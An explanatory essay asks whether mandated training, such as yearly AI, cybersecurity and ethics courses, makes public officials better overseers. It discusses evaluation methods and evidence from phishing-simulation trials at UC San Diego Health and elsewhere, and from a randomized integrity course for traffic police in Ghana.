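# Does mandated training make officials better overseers of technical systems?

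## What mandated training is and how its effects are measured

Mandated training is a course that a law, a regulation or an employer requires people to complete. Public employees take such courses on computer security, ethics and harassment, and more recently on artificial intelligence, with training rules that cover whole workforces in Texas, Washington DC and the European Union. Most are short, general awareness courses, usually online and yearly, with a record of who finished. Some of the people who take them are overseers, meaning officials who buy, approve, supervise or audit a technical system and can object to it. Whether a mandated course makes them better overseers depends on what their job involves and what counts as evidence of improvement.

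### What overseers do

Officials' work on an AI system starts long before it is in use. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, sets out the steps for buying AI. An agency first gathers a team from fields such as purchasing, IT, privacy and law. The team lists the risks and makes an early judgement on whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning that its output would be the main basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, someone's housing, credit or safety. Officials then ask vendors to demonstrate their products in conditions close to real use, write the requirements, and test what the bidders offer as far as practicable. The contract has to let the agency re-test the system at regular intervals on data that the vendor cannot see, so that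 the vendor cannot tune the product to the test. After the award, officials monitor performance and, where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using the system.

These judgements are difficult and varied. The people who write the requirements have to foresee what could go wrong, and those who score the bids have to judge whether accuracy claims are sound.

Other officials take over once the system is running. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system in use. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, including certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement. Companies must supply these systems in a form that lets the person overseeing them understand their limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it,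 and stop the system safely. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that an organisation using such a system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines one. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

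### Why legislatures choose a course

A yearly online course seems modest compared with that list of tasks, but its low cost helps explain its appeal to legislatures. Texas lawmakers passed a compulsory AI course for state and local employees in 2025. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) projected no significant cost to the state, on the assumption that agencies could absorb it. Eight days earlier, the Board had estimated that a different Texas bill, in the version reported by a House committee, would cost about $7.3 million over two years and require ten new staff. That bill would have set standards for government AI, reviewed how agencies deploy it and run a programme for testing systems before use.

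An hour-long course for 100,000 employees takes up about fifty years of full-time work, a cost that doesn't appear on any budget line.

Courses can also be introduced quickly, and they leave records that auditors can check. The Texas law took effect about three months after the final vote, less time than many agencies need to hire a specialist. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512*, employers report "the percentage of employee completion" on a form, and local governments must arrange periodic audits. A local government that fails to comply may have to repay certain state grants.

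Employers also have a legal reason to train staff, because training can help protect them from liability. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of Canton, Ohio v. Harris* (1989) that a city can, in some circumstances, be liable for violating people's constitutional rights because it failed to train its employees. In that case, police arrested a woman and called no medical help, although she was incoherent when they asked if she needed any. The bar is high, because the failure to train must amount to "deliberate indifference" to the rights of the people the untrained staff deal with, as the Court put it in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011). Private employers have a similar reason to train staff. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, advises that training can form part of an employer's legal defence in harassment cases.

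A course can still be useful, but it can also serve its sponsor well without changing what anybody does at work, since the easiest evidence to produce in court is a record that staff attended. A task force of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission made a similar complaint in 2016. The law firm Weintraub summarized it as saying that much harassment training had been "too focused on simply avoiding legal liability".

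### Four levels, and the completion rate below them

Trainers have four standard terms for assessing whether a course worked: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The terms come from four articles that Don Kirkpatrick began to publish in a trade journal in November 1959. According to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009), he did not call them levels at the time.

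- Reaction is what participants think of the course. The officials fill in a form and rate the session as useful.
- Learning is what they gained from it. In a test at the end, they can explain why a vendor's claim of 95 per cent accuracy means little if the vendor chose the test cases.
- Behaviour is what they do with it back at work. When the next bid arrives, they ask for a trial on the agency's own data. Researchers call this step transfer.
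- Results are what the organisation or the public gets out of it. The agency signs fewer contracts for systems that fail, and fewer citizens receive a wrong decision.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. People can enjoy a lecture and learn nothing, or pass a test and forget the answer by the time a bid comes in. The more important levels are also harder to measure. A satisfaction form is easy to collect, whereas results take years to appear and have many causes besides the course. Results are especially hard to measure for oversight, because its successes are often things that did not happen, such as the purchase of a bad system. Researchers therefore tend to measure behaviour they can count, such as whether employees click on a mock scam email sent by their employer.

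Most mandates record only the completion rate, the share of staff who finished the course. That figure falls below all four levels, since it does not show even whether people liked the course. An employee who clicks through the slides with the sound off counts the same as one who takes notes. *Training Evaluation*, from the US personnel agency OPM, explains that the agency bases its evaluation guide on Kirkpatrick's model, but the regulation requires agencies to report data on completed training events.

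### Comparing people who took the course with people who did not

Suppose a ministry trains its purchasing officers, and over the next year they reject more weak bids. The course may be the reason, but so may a new minister, a scandal in the newspapers or a run of unusually bad bids. To separate the effect of the course from these other causes, researchers need a control group of comparable officers who work under the same conditions over the same period but do not get the training.

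It is hard to find comparable groups of trained and untrained officers. If officers choose whether to attend, the keen ones will sign up, and they probably rejected more weak bids even before the training. The bias can also run the other way, if managers send officers who have caused trouble. A randomized trial avoids both problems by assigning the training by chance. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups about equal in keenness, experience and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance could produce is then due to the training. Chance can produce larger differences in small trials, so researchers publish a range of plausible values around each estimate.

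A mandate makes it hard to find an untrained comparison group, because it covers everyone. One solution is to vary the timing. *Civil service reform and anti-corruption*, a project summary from the UK-funded research programme GI-ACE, describes this design for ethics training in Nepal and Bangladesh. A lottery assigns some civil servants to take the course in a first period and a "wait-listed" group to take it in a second, so the second group serves as the control until its turn comes. Everyone is eventually trained, and the government can still learn whether the training had an effect. The same project had earlier surveyed 23,000 civil servants in ten countries. Such a survey can show whether people who have had ethics training behave differently from people who have not, but it cannot show that the training is the reason.

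Trials measure different things on different scales, so researchers often make their effects comparable by converting them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If officers average 60 on a test with an SD of 10, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of them score between 50 and 70. A course that adds 5 points then has an effect of 0.5 SD, which would lift an officer from the middle of the group past about 69 of every 100 colleagues. An effect of 0.2 SD would lift the same officer past about 58. But in a group with more varied scores, say an SD of 20, the same 5 points would count as only 0.25 SD.

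For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report the change in percentage points instead. If the share of staff who click on a fake email falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, that is a drop of two percentage points. It is also a 20 per cent relative reduction, and the company that sells the course may prefer to advertise that figure.

### Being offered a course and attending it

Some people offered a place in a training trial do not attend, so researchers can measure two effects, that of the offer and that of attending. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, defines the effect of the offer (the "intention-to-treat" effect) as the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the training and everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they took the training. The effect of attending covers only people who attended because they were offered a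 place.

An invented example shows how the effect of offering a course relates to the effect of attending it. A ministry has 400 purchasing officers. It picks 200 by lottery and offers them a course on judging AI bids, which 100 attend. Some months later all 400 take the same test. The officers who were offered the course average 65 points and the others average 60, so the offer raised the average score by 5 points. But half of the officers who were offered the course did not attend. If they gained nothing from the offer, the 100 who attended account for the whole gain of 1,000 points (200 officers times 5 points), which is 10 points each. *Treatment-on-the-Treated*, by the economist Jakiela, teaches the general rule, which is to divide the effect of the offer by its effect on attendance. Here that is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 points.

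Simply comparing the officers who attended with those who stayed away would overstate the effect of the training. If the attenders average 75 and the absentees 55, the gap is 20 points, twice the true effect, because the attenders were better at the task before the course.

The division depends on the assumption that the offer did nothing for people who stayed away. In *Threats to the integrity of the experiment*, Collins describes two ways this assumption can fail. The offer itself may have an effect, for example if officers infer from an invitation that the minister cares about bad bids. Or the effect of the training may spill over, as when those who attended brief their colleagues. If the absentees gained 2 points in one of these ways, the attenders gained 8, not 10.

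According to IZA World of Labor, a series that explains labour economics to policymakers, neither effect measures what would happen if the training became compulsory for everybody. The 10-point gain is for the officers who came when invited, and a mandate would bring in the other half. Those officers may resent the course and gain nothing, in which case the ministry would reach 100 per cent completion with an average gain of 5 points, the same as under the voluntary offer. Or they may gain more than the volunteers, because they started lower and had more to learn. Only a trial that makes attendance compulsory can show which happens.

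### From a course to better oversight

Take an official in a benefits office who works with a system that flags claims as possible fraud. The system is often wrong about people with irregular earnings. A course has covered this kind of error. For it to help a claimant, all of the following must hold:

1. The official learned the point, in a form specific enough to use.
2. The official still remembers it when it matters, perhaps ten months later.
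3. The official notices the occasion. Nothing on the screen marks this claim as the sort that the course was about.
4. The official has the time and the information to check, which means a manageable caseload and access to the claimant's records as well as the system's score.
5. The official has the authority to set the flag aside, and is willing to use it.

A course directly affects what officials learn. With practice and repetition, it may also help them remember the material and notice problems. It does little to change their caseloads, access to records or power to overrule the system, which depend on the employer and the vendor contract.

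A group of philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists reached a similar list by starting from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can do this only with four things: the power to affect the system or its consequences, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and fitting intentions. This excludes mere observers and people with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the office ignores by default. Attention can fail through no fault of the person, for instance if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that job design also affects intentions, since people who find the role meaningful are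 more likely to want to do it well. These are conceptual arguments, and Sterz and colleagues present theirs as one workable definition among several. They are useful here because they separate what a person knows from what that person is in a position to do.

Training also differs from capacity, which is an organisation's actual ability to do a task. Training adds to skills, but capacity also depends on staff, time, authority and access to information. The European Commission text of the EU rule on who may oversee a high-risk system specifies people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", so a certificate alone would not satisfy the rule.

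Because all five conditions must hold together, weakness in any one limits what the others can achieve. Suppose, for simplicity, that each holds in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the rest. The official then catches the error in about 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). A course that raises learning to 100 per cent brings this to 41 per cent. If the official has no authority to set a flag aside, the figure is zero with or without the course. A trial that finds no change in behaviour is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because the course may have taught nothing, or it may have taught something that people had no chance to use in their jobs. Researchers can tell these apart only if they also measured learning or looked closely at the working conditions to which people returned.

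## Yearly security courses and phishing tests at a California health system

Many computer security courses concentrate on phishing, in which criminals send emails that pose as legitimate messages to get the reader to click a harmful link or type in a password. These courses are a good place to start because employers can send staff mock scam emails, known as simulated phishing. This lets researchers follow thousands of people at their normal work for months, which few other kinds of training allow.

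Many people must take these courses. According to the U.S. Navy's *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026), a message to its commands, civilian employees and contractors must take the Pentagon's online course every year so that the Navy complies with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the law on how federal agencies protect their computer systems. Grant Ho, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told the university that insurers and regulators often require the training outside government. Texas legislators modelled their compulsory AI course on the state's own security course, so the evidence here is also relevant to the AI course.

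### The San Diego trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system whose staff include doctors, nurses and people in finance, personnel and IT. The trial covered more than 19,500 employees and ran for eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023. In each round, every employee received one fake email from a set of ten. Some claimed that the employee's password had been stolen, and others were about a shared document, a speeding ticket or a new dress code. Employees who clicked on the link failed the test.

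The health system put each employee at random into one of five groups of about 3,950 people and kept them there throughout. The groups differed only in what appeared on the screen after a click:

- The control group saw an error page that did not mention phishing.
- One group saw a page of general tips on spotting phishing.
- One group answered a series of questions about a sample phishing email.
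- One group saw a page of tips about the very email they had clicked on, with its warning signs highlighted.
- One group answered questions about the email they had clicked on.

Researchers call this embedded training, because people get the lesson at the moment they make the mistake. The health system also varied the order of the emails within each group, so the results would not depend on who got the most convincing email first.

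### The yearly course

The same employees also had to take a yearly online security course from KnowBe4, with videos and quizzes largely about scams of this kind. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead compared employees by how recently they had taken the course, which varied because the health system had hired them on different dates and their courses fell due at different times of the year. When a fake email arrived, one nurse might have finished the course the week before and another eleven months before. Earlier studies had found that people lose what they learn in such courses within about one to five months, so if the course protected people, those who had just taken it should have clicked less.

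Staff who had recently taken the yearly course clicked on phishing tests about as often as everyone else, including people whose training was more than a year out of date. For each extra 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998, with a plausible range of 0.996 to 1.000. Over a full year, that makes the odds about 2 per cent lower, whereas they would have risen if the benefit of the course had faded.

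This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because everyone in it had been trained. The same pattern would appear if the course taught nothing or if its lessons never faded. The quiz studies make the second explanation unlikely, but the San Diego data cannot rule it out.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested a compulsory course more directly in a trial at a US financial technology firm. They randomly assigned some employees to watch videos and take a quiz, and others to do the same and then practise on sample emails. A small control group took the course only after the study. Each person received one fake email within about four months of the training. The click rate was 10.5 per cent among trained staff and 9.8 per cent among untrained staff. Trained staff were slightly more likely to report the email to the security team (9.7 against 8.9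 per cent). Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The health system needed most of its staff to take the course on time for compliance, so the untrained control group had only 462 of the 12,511 participants. With a control group that small, the trial could have missed a benefit of up to about two percentage points, but it does rule out a large one. There was also weak evidence that training helped with the most convincing emails, but the vendor that made the course had also written the emails, so staff may have recognised its style.

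### Training after a click

At San Diego, the embedded training slightly reduced later clicking. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14 per cent of the control group clicked, against about 12 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. UC San Diego's public summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, rounds this absolute difference to "2%". After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues found a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent.

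This figure is the effect of offering the training, as the previous section defined it. Only people who clicked saw a training page, so in any given month most members of the trained groups saw none. That dilutes the effect, but the same would happen at an employer that bought the same product, so this figure is the useful one for deciding whether to buy it.

In an organisation of 20,000 people, a drop of 1.7 percentage points means about 340 fewer clicks per round. Roughly 2,400 people would still click, and a criminal may need only one of them to do so. The share of San Diego staff who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 per cent in the first month to 56 per cent by the eighth.

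Most people who reached a training page did not read it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the type of page, ended immediately. To complete a session, staff had to click a button at the end to acknowledge the lesson, and they did so in only 24 per cent of sessions. Tiredness with repeated training doesn't seem to be the cause, because people completed their first session about as rarely (23 per cent) as later ones (24 per cent).

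The most encouraging result was that, among employees assigned to the question-and-answer training, those who had completed a session were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later test email than those who had not. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful with their email.

Ho and colleagues offer a reason to think that the interactive lesson itself helped. If careful people were simply more likely to finish, those who finished the static page of tips should also have done better than those who closed it, but they did not. However, finishing a static page took only a scroll and a click, whereas finishing the interactive version meant answering every question. People completed about 33 per cent of sessions with the general tips, against 16 per cent of sessions with the general questions, so the harder task may have picked out a more careful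 minority. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else.

### How a change of email can look like a successful course

Click rates varied far more among the ten emails than among the groups. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about a new vacation policy. An employer that tracks its click rate without a control group can therefore see a large improvement that comes from a change of email rather than from training.

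An employer might send the vacation email to 1,000 staff in January, train all of them in March and send the password email in June. If they clicked at the same rates as the San Diego employees who saw the general tips, 306 would click in January and 17 in June, and the employer could announce that clicking fell by 94 per cent after the course. The employer could also send both emails to another 1,000 comparable staff who got no training and who click at the rates of the San Diego control group.

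| | Clicks on vacation email (January) | Clicks on password email (June) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trained staff | 306 | 17 | 289 |
| 1,000 untrained staff | 310 | 16 | 294 |

The untrained staff improved slightly more. The whole fall came from the change of email, not the course. If the employer had sent the two emails in the opposite order, it would have concluded that the course made its staff much worse.

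Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported on phishing drills that the government ran for companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. At companies that had taken part before, 3.6 per cent of staff fell for the fake malware, compared with 8.0 per cent at companies taking part for the first time. The earlier drills may have helped, but companies that come back for another drill probably care more about security to begin with, and some careless ones may have dropped out.

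### Training pages and reminder emails

A longer trial elsewhere, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that a training page made employees more likely to fall for phishing emails. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance and transport company with a staff of more than 56,000 received eight fake emails each. Half of the recipients were randomly assigned to see a training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked on roughly 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks) for the other half. The half assigned to training was also more likely to go on to do something dangerous, such as typing in a password.

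Answers to a questionnaire suggest a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Nobody had to read the page, and the trial did not test compulsory training.

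In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered their login details saw a training page. Others got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing, not even that they had failed.

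Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9 per cent of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7 per cent with the training page and 1.5 per cent with the warning email. These percentages represent 10, 1 and 2 people, so the difference between the page and the warning is not meaningful. The warning did better than the training page on clicks, which were more common. With the warning, 6.6 per cent clicked on all three emails, against 12.6 per cent with the training page.

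Lain and colleagues also interviewed 25 participants. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, and the few who had read it said they already knew the advice. Several blamed the volume of email. One had clicked on all three links because opening links was how he or she worked. These people had the knowledge but did not use it at the right moment, so another lesson would do little for them. An official who knows that a system makes mistakes could have the same problem when approving two hundred of its outputs by the end of the day.

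The trial also tested mandatory training. Employees who failed twice after a warning had to take the training, and they did no better afterwards than comparable employees who did not have to. But only about 20 people were required to take it, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

If the benefit comes from reminders, their timing should matter. Lain and colleagues suggest that timing explains part of the disagreement between trials. Their test emails arrived within weeks of one another, while an employee in the 15-month trial might wait two months for the next one, and the extra alertness could have faded by then. If so, a yearly course would be much too infrequent to work as a reminder.

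### The evidence in favour of training

Plenty of research favours security training. In laboratory studies, people who have just had a lesson score higher on security quizzes and are better at spotting phishing emails. In *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, Kweon, Lee and colleagues (2021) analysed data on 7,089 Korean organisations and found that those with more security training had fewer security incidents.

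The Korean research measured break-ins, which matter more to an employer than clicks on harmless test emails. But organisations that spend more on training may also spend more on software, specialists and backups, any of which could explain the difference.

Some workplace research has also found benefits from training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, found that people who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat unsafe actions.

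That figure covers only people who completed the follow-up, and many people who fail once don't fail again even without training. In the control group of the six-week trial, more than two-thirds of those who fell for one email did not fall for another.

Several differences between the two bodies of work explain most of the disagreement:

- **What researchers measure.** A quiz tests learning, whereas a fake email tests behaviour.
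- **How much attention people pay.** Volunteers in one laboratory study spent about 15 minutes on the training. At San Diego, most visits to a training page lasted a few seconds.
- **Whether there is an untrained group.** Several workplace studies with good results followed click rates over time without one, so easier emails could have produced the improvement.

The laboratory results could still be correct despite these points. Training can teach people to recognise phishing when they sit down to learn it, but busy employees rarely do, and an employer can make them complete a course but cannot make them concentrate on it.

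### What defenders of training can reply

One reply is that the trials tested poor training. Ho and colleagues accept that very different methods, such as live instructors who respond to each person's misunderstandings, might do much better, though at a higher cost. The design of the training page may matter too. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records of 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or habits.

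Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing a training page itself raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this increase. The university had not assigned the designs at random, and everyone who clicked saw some kind of page, so the results justify testing those designs but not yet relying on them.

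A stronger reply is that click rates don't measure the most useful thing staff do, which is to report suspicious emails. One report can let a security team block an attack on everyone else. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting such emails. About 10 per cent of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. About 68 per cent of employees' reports were correct. Over the last five months, their reports pointed to 252 large campaigns by real attackers. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day.

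Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so the San Diego results don't show whether training increases it. Where researchers have measured reporting, training has not clearly increased it. The compulsory course at the financial technology firm made no significant difference, nor did the promise of a box of chocolates in the six-week trial. Employees in the 15-month trial had an easy way to raise concerns and a team that dealt with them. An official who doubts an AI system's output needs much the same.

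Technical changes can also help more than lessons do. In the 15-month trial, a short warning at the top of a suspicious email cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427, or by almost two-thirds. The company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so staff may have learned to associate them with tests, and warnings on real emails might work less well. Ho and colleagues recommend that employers with limited money look first at physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, both of which can protect people who click.

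### The Pentagon's cut

The US military has since reduced its own requirement, though not because of these trials. On 30 September 2025, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the services to "relax the mandatory frequency for Cybersecurity training". The order, in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), sets no new interval. Its stated reason is that troops should concentrate on fighting wars.

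In February 2026, the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* reduced the course requirement for soldiers and civilian staff to once every five years. Within a few months, the Pentagon had moved military personnel to a three-year cycle, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* reported, and kept the yearly course for civilians and contractors. The Navy adopted the same split in August.

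Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that the Army had found no difference in security outcomes between yearly training and less burdensome methods. That fits the San Diego results, but Garciga gave no figures. Critics said the cut was risky at a time of growing threats, and an expert quoted in Tech.co's *US DoD Will Cut Back on Mandatory Cybersecurity Training* called yearly training "critical".

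The military could have tested who was right with a staggered lottery like the one used for ethics training in Nepal and Bangladesh. It would have chosen at random which units moved to the longer interval first and sent all units the same fake emails. Instead, the Army and the Navy each put their new rules into effect immediately for everyone they covered.

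## Ethics training for traffic police in Ghana

Most staff at San Diego spent only seconds on a phishing lesson, so the weak results there don't show whether a longer course, taught in person, would do better. Ethics training can help answer that question, but few of the many governments that give it to officials have measured its effects. Demmke (2025), in *Civil Service Ethics in Germany from an International Perspective*, notes a "conspicuous absence of empirical evidence" on whether ethics policies work. One of the few randomized trials took place in Ghana, where the head of the police ordered traffic officers to attend a two-day course on integrity.

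### What a survey of 23,000 civil servants can settle

Meyer-Sahling, Schuster and Mikkelsen (2018), in *Civil service management in developing countries*, surveyed 23,000 civil servants in Ghana, Malawi, Uganda, Brazil, Chile, Estonia, Albania, Kosovo, Bangladesh and Nepal about how the government hired, paid and promoted staff, and about their own attitudes and conduct. GI-ACE reports that ethics training was not associated with less corruption or more ethical behaviour. In Civil Service World's *What the UK civil service can learn from developing countries on pay*, the survey team wrote that 18 per cent of respondents in Chile were willing to act unethically in a hypothetical conflict of interest, with no statistical difference between those who had taken ethics training and those who had not. GI-ACE's *Civil service reform and anti-corruption in developing countries* lists hiring on merit,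 effective performance management and competitive pay as practices that were associated with less corruption.

A finding like this could occur even if the course works. Suppose 30 per cent of staff take bribes in a customs office and 20 per cent do in a records office. After a scandal the government trains the customs staff, and the course cuts their rate to 20 per cent. A survey the next year would find the same rate among trained and untrained staff, so the course would look useless. Trained staff may also admit to more wrongdoing because the course taught them to recognise it.

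Meyer-Sahling and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They surveyed people at a single point in time, relied on what those people said about themselves and their workplaces, and offer the results as a starting point for discussion. The survey is still some evidence against ethics training as governments usually provide it, because a large, general benefit would probably have shown up among so many people. It provides little evidence about what a better course could do.

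### Two days of training, by order

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious course with traffic police around Accra, Ghana's capital. About 60 per cent of Ghanaians think that most or all police officers are corrupt. An officer who catches a driver speeding can give a warning or take the driver to the station and file a case, which a judge settles with a fine. A bribe can end the matter at any point. In 2010 the government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery, but researchers who followed long-haul trucks found that bribery rose.

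The region has 33 police districts with a traffic unit. The researchers left out the headquarters district, whose officers work all over the region, and chose 21 of the other 32 at random for training. They randomized by district instead of by officer because officers work in small teams and would have passed the lessons on to untrained colleagues. In the chosen districts, only the officers not due on the road in the training weeks could attend, about half of the total. The head of the police sent each of these officers a letter directing them to attend.

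Because the duty roster mostly decided who attended, the results are not limited to volunteers, and the trial comes close to measuring how a compulsory course affects the people required to take it. Those who attended were slightly younger and lower in rank, though, so senior officers may have found it easier to stay away.

Bruno Schettini, a former inspector in Brazil's highway police and a member of the research team, taught groups of 30 to 45 officers for one day a week over two weeks. On the first day, officers discussed why they had joined the police, described the officer they had once hoped to be and compared that ideal with the average officer today. They also worked through difficult situations in small groups and acted out conversations with drivers. On the second day, they watched a 12-minute film about how Schettini's own force had reduced corruption, and each wrote down a goal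 for their unit, to keep in their wallet. They ended with a group dance modelled on the Māori haka. The exercises were meant to give officers a shared identity as "Agents of Change", on the theory that people act more honestly when they see honesty as part of their job and believe that colleagues will join in.

The researchers followed this up with WhatsApp groups, in which Schettini posted reminders about once a month for six months. About eight months after the course, the police held a ceremony and gave the trained officers a certificate, a letter of commendation and a lapel pin.

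### Catching dishonesty with a coin

The researchers surveyed officers before the course and again 20 months after it, in December 2020. They did the second survey by phone because of the pandemic, and the interviewers never mentioned the training. They reached 412 of the original 479 officers.

Asking police officers whether they are honest tells a researcher little, so the interview ended with a game. Each officer tossed a coin four times in private and told the interviewer how many tails had come up. Officers received 10 cedi, about 50 minutes' wages, for each tail they reported. Nobody could tell whether an individual officer who reported four tails had lied or been lucky, but in a large group of honest players, about 31 per cent should get three or four tails. In the control districts, 61 per cent of officers reported three or four, so about 30 in every 100 had claimed a result that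 they did not get.

Cheating in games of this kind is somewhat related to conduct elsewhere. Harris and colleagues cite research that linked cheating in similar games to absence from work among health workers in India and to fare evasion in France.

### What had changed after 20 months

The table shows the effect of assigning a district to the training and the effect of attending it. The effect of attending is about twice as large because about half of the officers attended.

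| Outcome after 20 months | Control districts | Effect of assignment | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and beliefs about the job | | +0.15 SD | +0.32 SD |
| Attitudes to citizens | | +0.16 SD | +0.34 SD |
| Reporting of misconduct | | +0.10 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Monitoring of junior officers | | +0.15 SD | +0.31 SD |
| Perceived corruption in the police | | +0.07 SD | +0.14 SD |
| Claimed three or four tails | 61% | −11 points | −23 points |
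| Claimed exactly three tails | 46% | −8 points | −17 points |
| Average number of tails claimed | 2.55 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

An effect of 0.34 SD would lift an officer from the middle of the group past about 63 of every 100 colleagues. That is a respectable result for two days of training, particularly so long afterwards. In the coin game, assignment to training removed a little over a third of the excess claims of three or four tails. (The text of the paper puts the effect of assignment on claims of exactly three tails at 18 points, but its tables show 8, and 17 to 18 for attending.)

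The results are less solid than they first appear. The average number of tails, which determined how much money officers took, hardly changed, though honest play would have lowered it to 2. The trial also covered only 32 districts and measured many outcomes. After Harris and colleagues corrected for both, chance alone could have produced the effects of assignment on values, attitudes to citizens and high coin claims in roughly 8 to 22 per cent of such trials, above the 5 per cent limit researchers usually use.

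Officers who had attended the course were 17 percentage points less likely than control officers to claim three or four tails, while their untrained colleagues in the same districts cheated as much as the control group. This is the pattern one would expect if the course itself changed people. But this interpretation assumes that the duty roster was close to random, which the researchers could not verify because the police did not give them the rosters.

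For oversight, the most relevant outcome is whether officers report misconduct. The researchers combined officers' answers about whether they know where to report it, whether they have ever done so and how often they discuss it with colleagues, and found no reliable change. An officer can evidently become more honest in private without becoming more willing to challenge a colleague, which an overseer has to do. Still, the trial was too small to rule out a benefit. The estimated effect on monitoring junior officers was as large as the one on values, but it was not reliable either, and it came from only the 248 officers who supervise others.

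Most of the improvement in attitudes came from the two lowest ranks, and the researchers found no clear effect on more senior officers. Values improved only among the roughly 60 per cent who said they had joined the police to serve the community. The groups are small, and the researchers had not planned all of these comparisons in advance. But the second result fits the design of the course, which aimed to revive the motive to serve and could do little for officers who never had it.

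### More cases on the road, for about three months

None of this shows what officers did at the roadside. The researchers had planned to survey minibus drivers and send observers along their routes to record police stops, but the pandemic made that impossible. Records of complaints against individual officers were also unavailable, so the researchers used the police's monthly totals of cases, convictions and fines in each district from 2017 to 2021. Many of these totals combined trained and untrained districts, which left 17 usable districts, 13 trained and only 4 in the control group. The next table shows how much higher the figures were in the trained districts than in the control districts, per officer per month.

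| Per officer per month | Control districts before the course | Months 1–3 after it | Months 4–6 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 0.19 | +0.26 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Convictions | 0.12 | +0.24 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Fines (cedi) | 65 | +126 | +123 | −16 |

In a district with 17 officers, this would raise the number of cases from about three a month to between seven and eight. The extra cases and convictions had largely disappeared after three months, and the extra fines after six. Over the whole period after the course, the trained districts filed no more cases than the others.

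Officers may have filed more cases because they took fewer bribes or because they worked harder, and the records don't show which. Either would be an improvement. But the size of the increase is a reason for caution. If the half of officers who attended were responsible for all of it, they must have filed nearly four times as many cases as before, which is a lot to expect from two days of training. With only four control districts, a crackdown by one or two local commanders could have produced part of the difference, and Harris and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

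### Why the change on the road faded

Twenty months after the course, trained officers still cheated less for money in a private game, but enforcement on the road had returned to normal within six months. Part of this difference may come from measurement. The researchers have monthly figures for traffic cases but measured attitudes and cheating only once. Perhaps the improvements in both were much larger at three months and had been fading too.

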